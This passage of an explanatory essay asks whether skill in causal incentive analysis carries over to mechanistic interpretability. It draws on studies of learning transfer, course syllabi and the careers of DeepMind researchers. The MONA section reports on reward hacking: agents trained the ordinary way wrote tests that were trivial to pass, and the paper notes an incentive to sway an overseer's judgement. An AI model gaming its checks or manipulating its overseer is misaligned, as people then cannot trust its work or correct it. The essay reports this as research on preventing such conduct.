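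They therefore ran a harder test. They telephoned 193 men taking a statistics course at the University of Michigan, half in the first week of term and half in the last, and presented the call as a survey of opinions about sport. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A good statistical answer is that an award-winning season depends partly on luck, which is unlikely to repeat. In the first week 16 per cent of students gave a statistical answer, compared with 37 per cent in the last. A question about batting averages showed a similar gain, from 50 to 70 per cent, but the course made no difference on two other questions. So the students used what they had learned without prompting, but most of those near the end of the course still missed the statistical explanation for the rookies.

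### Two years of graduate school

A researcher changing fields brings years of training. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) tested new graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at Michigan, and retested them two years later. Some of the questions were about confounding, including one in which a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by saying that crime has fallen by 12 per cent. The best reply is that crime fell by 18 per cent in similar cities nearby.

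Students improved at the kinds of reasoning their subjects had made them practise. On the statistical and causal questions, psychology students improved a great deal and medical students improved substantially, but law and chemistry students did not improve significantly. Law, psychology and medical students all got better at questions about if-then rules, which resemble the permissions and obligations that lawyers work with.

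Comparing students with their earlier selves removes much of the problem that people who choose psychology may differ from people who choose chemistry. The samples included 87 medical students and 77 law students, but only 24 psychology students and 18 chemistry students.

A follow-up at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared first-year and third-year students. In the more social branches of psychology, the average score on statistical and causal questions was 40.5 per cent in the first year and 64.2 per cent in the third. In the branches closer to natural science, such as physiological psychology, it was 47.4 per cent in the first year and 36.1 per cent in the third, a difference that could easily be chance. Lehman and colleagues point out that both kinds of psychologist learn the same formal rules, and suggest that social psychologists improve more because they apply the rules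 to everyday events. Some groups had only eight or nine students, so this evidence is tentative.

If they are right, working through many different causal problems will prepare a researcher for a new field better than learning Pearl's definitions in the abstract. An incentive analyst who has drawn diagrams of recommenders, grading models and shutdown buttons has had more of this practice than an interpretability researcher who has patched only one kind of network on one kind of prompt.

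### The sceptics

Recent reviews are much less encouraging about cognitive training, which aims to improve general mental abilities through activities such as memory exercises or music lessons. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) pooled earlier meta-analyses, which had found hardly any benefit beyond the trained task and similar ones. *Cognitive training* (Gobet and Sala, 2023) concludes that the overall effect of far transfer is zero, with little or no real variation between types of training.

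*Near and far transfer*, however, reanalysed Sala and Gobet's data on music lessons and found a significant benefit. It attributes their null result partly to the exclusion of near-transfer effects from the music groups but not from the comparison groups. The review *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training* describes near transfer as beyond dispute but far transfer as still hotly debated.

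This dispute is about whether practice, such as memory exercises, improves a general ability, whereas Fong's students learned a specific rule and were then given problems to which it applied. The sceptical reviews are therefore a good reason not to expect causal modelling to make anyone a better programmer or a sharper thinker in general, but a weaker reason to doubt that people who know what a natural indirect effect is can use the idea in a new field.

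There are reasons to be cautious about the hopeful results too. Richard Nisbett co-wrote both the statistics study and the graduate-school study, which are nearly forty years old. Fong and colleagues also deliberately avoided problems that almost nobody could solve without training, and choosing the right control for a patching experiment may be such a problem.

### What this predicts for the two fields

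None of these experiments taught anyone to draw a causal diagram, though the questions about confounding come closest. Together, the experiments still suggest that formulas shared between fields will help most when the learner notices the overlap.

Everitt and colleagues and Vig and colleagues both use Pearl's term "indirect effect", so a reader who knows it from one paper will recognise it in the other. But "noising", "denoising" and "circuit" offer no such clue, so an incentive analyst could read a whole paper about noising without realising that it measures a familiar quantity, just as students who knew the fortress story by heart failed to use it. A colleague could fix this with one sentence that names the quantity in Pearl's terms.

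The research on comparison suggests a simple exercise in which a learner calculates the simplified recommender's effect through opinion, first as an incentive and then as a patch, and writes down what the two calculations have in common. The learner should also note where they differ, because the parade story shows how much the surrounding problem matters.

Someone who recognises the formula still has to apply it. Most of the students who got the hint could finish the puzzle, because dividing the rays takes no medical training, but patching a network requires code, a suitable set of prompts and some knowledge of how networks react to interference. The experiments on analogy are therefore probably better evidence of how quickly someone will understand a paper in the other field than of how soon they could write one.

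### What interpretability courses ask for

Guides and courses give indirect evidence, since they show what experienced researchers expect newcomers to know. *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, by Nanda and Smith, lists linear algebra, basic probability and calculus, Python, introductory machine learning and a thorough understanding of transformers, but not causal inference.

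Neel Nanda's 2025 guide for aspiring interpretability researchers assumes basic Python and some machine learning. Nanda recommends spending at most a month full-time on the essentials, which include activation patching, and then learning by doing research. He suggests starting with two to four weeks of small projects, each lasting one to five days, before longer ones. He warns academics in particular against reading papers for months before writing any code.

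Nanda also says that people with a research background in another field should expect to relearn at least some of their instincts, although he hopes they will learn faster than others. He is describing both negative and positive transfer, and although this is one mentor's opinion, it comes from experience with many newcomers. He adds that people entirely new to interpretability have often published at a leading conference within a few months, working full-time with a mentor. If so, already knowing causal inference can save only a limited amount of time at the start, though it might still improve the quality of the work, which is harder to see from a publication record.

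Two university courses from spring 2026 give causal methods very different amounts of time. Stanford (2026) says its course has "a particular emphasis on causal methods". Six of its ten taught sessions cover interventions or causal analysis, including one each on the theory of causal abstraction, mediation and designing counterfactuals. Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop distributed alignment search, is one of the instructors. Neither the course page nor Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* lists any prerequisites, in causal inference or anything else. Three quarters of the grade depends on reproducing and explaining a key figure from a published paper.

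Northeastern University (2026) lists linear algebra, probability, deep learning, Python and the PyTorch library as prerequisites for its course. In one week, students cover causal localisation, including activation patching, and run mediation experiments for their projects. A later week covers circuits.

| | Stanford | Northeastern |
|---|---|---|
| Stated prerequisites | None on the course page or syllabus | Linear algebra, probability, deep learning, Python, PyTorch |
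| Causal methods | Six of ten taught sessions | One dedicated week, plus related work on circuits |
| Main project | Reproduce and explain a figure from a published paper | Write a research paper of publishable quality |

Both courses teach causal methods without requiring students to know them already, perhaps because the methods are quick to learn or because too few applicants have studied them. Requiring causal inference would exclude many capable programmers, whereas a student who cannot program would struggle from the first assignment. The prerequisite lists therefore show which gaps would stop a beginner from taking part, but they are much weaker evidence about what makes a good researcher. Even so, an incentive analyst cannot assume that knowing Pearl's causal methods will make up for not knowing PyTorch.

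Northeastern also tries to solve the transfer problem in a different way, by forming teams that each combine a doctoral student from outside computer science, at least one graduate student in computing and a mentor from an interpretability laboratory. The doctoral student contributes expertise on a concept that the team will look for in a language model. An incentive analyst could fill a similar role by supplying a predicted incentive and the rival hypotheses, while colleagues who know neural networks run the experiments. Nobody on such a team has to master both fields, but members need enough shared vocabulary to notice when they are discussing the same quantity.

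### How AI agents change the balance

Coding is an obvious barrier for an incentive analyst who wants to run patching experiments, and AI systems have been lowering it. In his September 2025 guide, Nanda called it a mistake not to make language models a core part of one's coding work. He had seen a striking improvement between successive groups of researchers he mentored, and attributed a good part of it to better models. In one day, one of those researchers had built a working agent that used GPT-5 to find differences between models. Basic agents could also solve "auditing games", in which an investigator tries to discover a goal deliberately trained into a model.

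AI agents have become much more capable since then. When an agent writes and runs the patching code, the researcher can spend more time deciding which two inputs to compare, what each hypothesis predicts and whether the result supports the claim. Incentive analysts practise answering such questions, so their training should become more valuable relative to coding skill. The advantage may not last, because agents can also propose hypotheses and design experiments.

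Knowledge of neural networks should keep more of its value than fluency in code. In the GPT-2 experiment by Makelov and colleagues, an agent could correctly report that patching one direction reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7 per cent. But a person or another agent would still have to think of patching the whole layer to discover that the result was misleading.

Agents could also help researchers notice similarities between problems. An incentive analyst can use a language model trained on both fields' literature to find out that an unfamiliar patching method computes a familiar quantity. This is roughly how the hint helped the students who had read the fortress story. Researchers could routinely ask an agent which known problem a new one resembles. Some of the suggested analogies will be false, like the idea of spreading the radiation out over time, so researchers still have to check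 that the two problems match in the relevant ways.

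## Researchers who have worked in both fields

Researchers' careers are more direct evidence than learning experiments of how well skill carries over between incentive analysis and interpretability, because anyone who has published in both fields had the chance to reuse what they knew. Few people have done so, and nearly all of them worked at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). Most used less causal modelling in their interpretability papers than one might expect from their earlier work.

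### The Causal Incentives Working Group

Ryan Carey, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020. According to FHI, the group also included other researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto. Everitt and colleagues built *Agent Incentives*, one of the group's first four papers, from two preprints of 2019 and 2020 that predated the group.

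The group's website, Causal Incentives, lists 20 papers from 2019 to 2024 by a total of 26 authors. The subjects include fairness, deception, harm, human control and games between several agents, but none of the short descriptions mentions a network's activations. For newcomers, the site recommends Pearl's books and general works on AI safety, but nothing specifically about interpretability.

In the abstract of a London talk, Everitt (2022) listed interpretability, incentive design and path-specific effects among the techniques that could together reduce the risks of advanced AI. At the time, Everitt led a small DeepMind team working on causal approaches to safety.

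Some of the 26 authors went into other parts of AI safety. Elizabeth Barnes, who co-wrote the 2019 forerunner of *Agent Incentives*, later founded METR, which tests what AI models can do. Lewis Hammond became research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies problems that arise when many AI systems interact. Hammond's case looks more like transfer than Barnes's, because his papers with the group were about influence diagrams with several agents. Barnes co-wrote only one paper on the list, years before METR existed.

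Four of the 26 (Shane Legg, Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and Sebastian Farquhar) co-wrote at least one of four DeepMind interpretability papers from 2023. Others among the 26 may have published on interpretability elsewhere.

### From agents to networks at DeepMind

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote *Agent Incentives* and the 2020 report on the agents in the T-shaped maze. The report's nine authors all belonged to DeepMind's "AGI Safety Analysis" team. They included Pedro Ortega, who also co-wrote *Agent Incentives*, as well as Tom McGrath and Vladimir Mikulik, who soon moved into interpretability. In 2023, McGrath, Mikulik and Legg wrote the paper on self-repair with Matthew Rahtz and János Kramár.

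The two projects used similar methods. Déletang and colleagues fixed the random seed of their simulator so that a run would repeat exactly, then changed one thing partway through and compared the new run with the old. One of their case studies tested whether an agent kept information in its internal memory or stored it in the environment, for example through its own position. Both kinds of agent behave the same way if left alone, but if a researcher changes the environment halfway through a run, an agent that relied on the environment will go wrong. Déletang and colleagues changed only environments and behaviour, but pointed out that researchers could also intervene on an agent's internal state, as the study of self-repair did with a language model.

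This is the best evidence of people taking a causal method from the study of agents into interpretability. However, McGrath could also have learned how to study networks from other work, since by 2022 he had co-written research on the concepts that game-playing agents learn. In their review of related work, McGrath and colleagues trace the use of causal methods on networks to Vig and colleagues, for mediation analysis, and Geiger and colleagues, for causal abstraction. They do not mention influence diagrams there.

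Kenton, Kumar and Farquhar came to interpretability from work closer to incentive analysis. They were the first three authors of *Discovering Agents*, the 2022 paper that defines an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects. The following year, they contributed to three interpretability papers between them:

- Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built transformers that carry out known programs. Farquhar, McGrath and Mikulik were among the authors.
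- Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied why some networks memorise their training data and only much later learn a general rule, which researchers call *grokking*. Kenton and Kumar were co-authors.
- Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested methods for finding out what a language model knows from its activations. Kenton and Mikulik were co-authors.

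Two years later, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) used a causal influence diagram to analyse a new way of training agents. Three of the co-authors, David Lindner, Vikrant Varma and Rohin Shah, had already written interpretability papers.

| Person | Incentive or agent analysis | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Incentives (2019–2021), agent behaviour (2020) | Self-repair (2023) |
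| Tom McGrath | Agent behaviour (2020) | Compiled transformers, self-repair (2023) |
| Vladimir Mikulik | Agent behaviour (2020) | Compiled transformers, self-repair, knowledge discovery (2023) |
| Zachary Kenton | Discovering agents (2022) | Grokking, knowledge discovery (2023) |
| Ramana Kumar | Incentives (2019–2021), discovering agents (2022) | Grokking (2023) |
| Sebastian Farquhar | Path-specific objectives, discovering agents (2022), MONA (2025) | Compiled transformers, knowledge discovery (2023) |
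| David Lindner | MONA (2025) | Compiled transformers (2023) |
| Vikrant Varma | MONA (2025) | Grokking, knowledge discovery (2023) |
| Rohin Shah | MONA (2025) | Grokking, knowledge discovery (2023) |

### How much causal modelling they used

Of the four interpretability papers from 2023, only the one on self-repair presents its experiments in terms of structural causal models. The other three use some of the same reasoning but little of the formalism.

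Tracr converts a short program, such as one that computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x", into the weights of a transformer. It first builds a graph with a node for each operation in the program, then turns the graph into weights. In the resulting network, one dimension of the residual stream records whether the current letter is "x" and another holds the fraction. Because researchers know the right explanation in advance, they can check whether an interpretability method finds it. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing causal tracing, a form of activation patching, this way. An incentive analyst would be used to starting from a graph that is correct by construction, but a programmer would be too, and Tracr's graphs come from a programming language designed to describe transformers.

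In the grokking paper, Varma and colleagues propose that a network can contain two circuits that both fit the training data perfectly, one that memorises the answers and one that applies a general rule. Training usually includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. The general circuit takes longer to learn but can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it. Memorising takes larger weights as the dataset grows, while the general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. They therefore predicted that a network that had already learned the rule would go back to memorising if it continued training on a small enough part of the data, and they confirmed this by training many small transformers with different amounts of data and strengths of weight decay. The paper uses neither structural causal models nor patching.

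Their theory is also relevant to a question that incentive analysis leaves open: which of two optimal policies training will produce. In the T-shaped maze, following the floor and following the pill were both optimal, and the causal graph doesn't show which to expect. Varma and colleagues give a reason why training would produce one of two equally accurate solutions rather than the other, but they tested it only on small artificial tasks, and they acknowledge that grokking can also happen without weight decay. Kenton and Kumar might have brought this question from their work on agents, but nothing in the paper shows that they did.

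The paper on knowledge discovery is a better case, because Farquhar and Kenton were two of its three equal lead authors. The main method it tested, *contrast-consistent search*, tries to find out whether a model considers a statement true without using any correct answers. It shows the model a question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". It then trains a classifier on the model's activations to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising

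(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero if the classifier rules out one of the answers. The method's inventors hoped that few features of a model other than its knowledge would fit this pattern.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions fits it perfectly. If *h* is 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, a classifier that sets p⁺ = *h* and p⁻ = 1 − *h* makes both terms zero, even if *h* has nothing to do with the truth.

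They then showed that this happens in practice. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Many of the classifiers learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50 per cent). When they instead added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, the classifiers predicted Alice's opinion.

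They reasoned much as a causal analyst would, though they did not overwrite any activations or draw a causal graph. They added the words at random, so the words carried no information about the reviews, and a classifier that followed them could do no better than chance. They described the general difficulty as one of "identification issues" and pointed out a rival explanation for their own result. The classifiers might only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice in the prompt, rather than tracking Alice's opinion.

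Farquhar and Kenton might have learned to think this way from their work on causal models of agents, but people can learn it in other ways. Levinstein and Herrmann, who are not among the working group's authors, had also argued in 2023 that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a method has found the truth. Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to an earlier machine learning result about whether a network can separate the underlying factors in its data without labels.

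### From interpretability to incentives

MONA is the clearest case of interpretability researchers contributing to incentive analysis. It addresses *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to consider all its future rewards, so it may learn to write tests that are easy to pass. MONA trains each action on its immediate reward and on an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what the action led to.

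Farquhar and colleagues used the graph test for instrumental control incentives to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the agent's utility through every later state and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, the utility for the current action does not depend on later states and rewards, so the agent has no incentive to control them. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement, for example by making a bad action look promising.

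Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether the trained agents behaved as the diagram suggested. In the programming task, agents trained in the ordinary way learned to write tests that were trivial to pass because they all had the same correct output, while agents trained with MONA did not. They add that removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model may hack rewards for reasons that this stage of training did not create.

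It is hard to tell how much Lindner, Varma and Shah had to learn about incentive analysis, because the diagram and theorem are a small part of the paper and Farquhar, one of its four core contributors, had already co-written two papers in the field. Farquhar and colleagues call the proof straightforward once the diagram is drawn, which suggests that a newcomer could learn to apply the basic test to a new training method fairly quickly.

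The concepts are also easy to confuse. The paper informally describes an agent as having an incentive to control a variable if the agent could get more utility by controlling it directly, which is closer to value of control. The theorem does not depend on this wording, but a reader who learned the concept from it would misapply the concept to variables that the agent cannot influence.

A search for other moves in this direction found no clearer case.

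### Separate origins of causal interpretability

Most of the causal methods in interpretability did not come from incentive analysts. Vig and colleagues, who worked on language processing, took mediation analysis directly from Pearl. They published their study of gender bias in 2020, the same year that Carey and colleagues used nested counterfactuals to define an instrumental control incentive. The two groups' definitions coincide because both started from Pearl's work, so the match did not require anyone to move between the fields.

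Causal abstraction came to interpretability largely through Stanford. Atticus Geiger studied linguistics there, and Thomas Icard is a Stanford philosopher who works on logic and causation. Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures* include a talk on causal interpretability that Geiger gave in autumn 2025. The outline lists steering a model's activations, mediation analysis, interchange interventions, distributed alignment search and the design of counterfactuals, but not decisions, utilities or incentives.

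Geiger, who came to interpretability from language and philosophy, gave the lecture on behalf of Goodfire, an interpretability company. McGrath, who had worked on the causal analysis of agents, wrote a February 2026 post for the same company's blog.

Zhijing Jin, who joined the University of Toronto after a doctorate in Germany and Switzerland, has worked on both language processing and causal inference. Filan's short 2024 interview with Jin, *Zhijing Jin on LLMs, Causality, and Multi-Agent Systems*, is the closest thing to a first-person account of what carries over. Jin became interested in language processing as an undergraduate and combined it with causal inference during the doctorate.

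Jin gives the example of statisticians who had to work out whether smoking causes cancer without forcing anyone to smoke, and says "we can totally shift all these tools to LLMs". This seems too optimistic, because methods for finding causes without experiments are much less useful inside a network, where researchers can run experiments.

Filan's side of the conversation shows how partial knowledge of causal inference can mislead. Filan had studied a little of it and remembered it as a way to infer causes from correlations between random variables. In a network with no randomness, everything is perfectly correlated in some sense, so Filan asked how causal methods could work there. Jin answered by comparing the problem to neuroscience. Recording which brain cells are active during a task reveals only correlations, while studying patients with brain damage reveals what happens when a region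 stops working. In a language model, researchers can cause the damage themselves. A newcomer trained mainly to infer graphs from data might share Filan's doubt, but an incentive analyst, who is used to intervening on known graphs, probably would not.

Jin also wants to know whether language models understand the consequences of their actions, a question close to the concerns of incentive analysts. One of Jin's studies put several models in a simulated village with a shared resource. Each round, the models decided how much to harvest, discussed the results and made plans, and many of them used up the resource early. The study examined the models' behaviour, and Jin does not mention influence diagrams in the interview. Causal thinking may therefore help a researcher work on both networks and agents without any contact with the field of incentive analysis.

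### Other explanations for the overlap

The four interpretability papers from 2023 have twelve authors between them. Legg, McGrath, Mikulik, Kenton, Kumar and Farquhar had already worked on incentives or the causal analysis of agents. The other six, Lindner, Varma, Shah, Rahtz, Kramár and Johannes Gasteiger, do not appear on the working group's list or in the report by Déletang and colleagues, so people with no record of such work also contributed to these papers. Two of them, Varma and Shah, led the work on grokking. The even split is not evidence of how common moves between the fields are, because the search began with people known to have worked in both.

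A shared employer could explain much of the pattern. By 2023, DeepMind may have wanted more of its safety researchers to study language models, whatever they had worked on before. Legg's authorship is even weaker evidence, because a senior leader may contribute to many projects without running the experiments. General ability is also a confounder, because people who are good at mathematics and learn quickly are more likely to succeed in both fields, even if neither field teaches them anything useful for the other.

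Author lists also don't show the skill that people share without changing fields. McGrath and colleagues thank Joseph Halpern, who helped develop the theory of causal abstraction, and Tim Genewein, who had worked on the 2020 report about agents. They also thank Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two prominent interpretability researchers. Farquhar and Mikulik gave advice on the grokking paper. A team that needs a causal modeller's knowledge may therefore be able to get it from a few conversations.

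The largest gap in the record is failed attempts to change fields. An incentive analyst who gave up on learning interpretability after six months would probably have published nothing about it. None of the nine people in the table seems to have written about which skills carried over or which habits they had to unlearn, so there is little evidence of how hard the move was even for those who succeeded. Interviews could fill part of this gap, especially if they included people who had tried to move and gone back.
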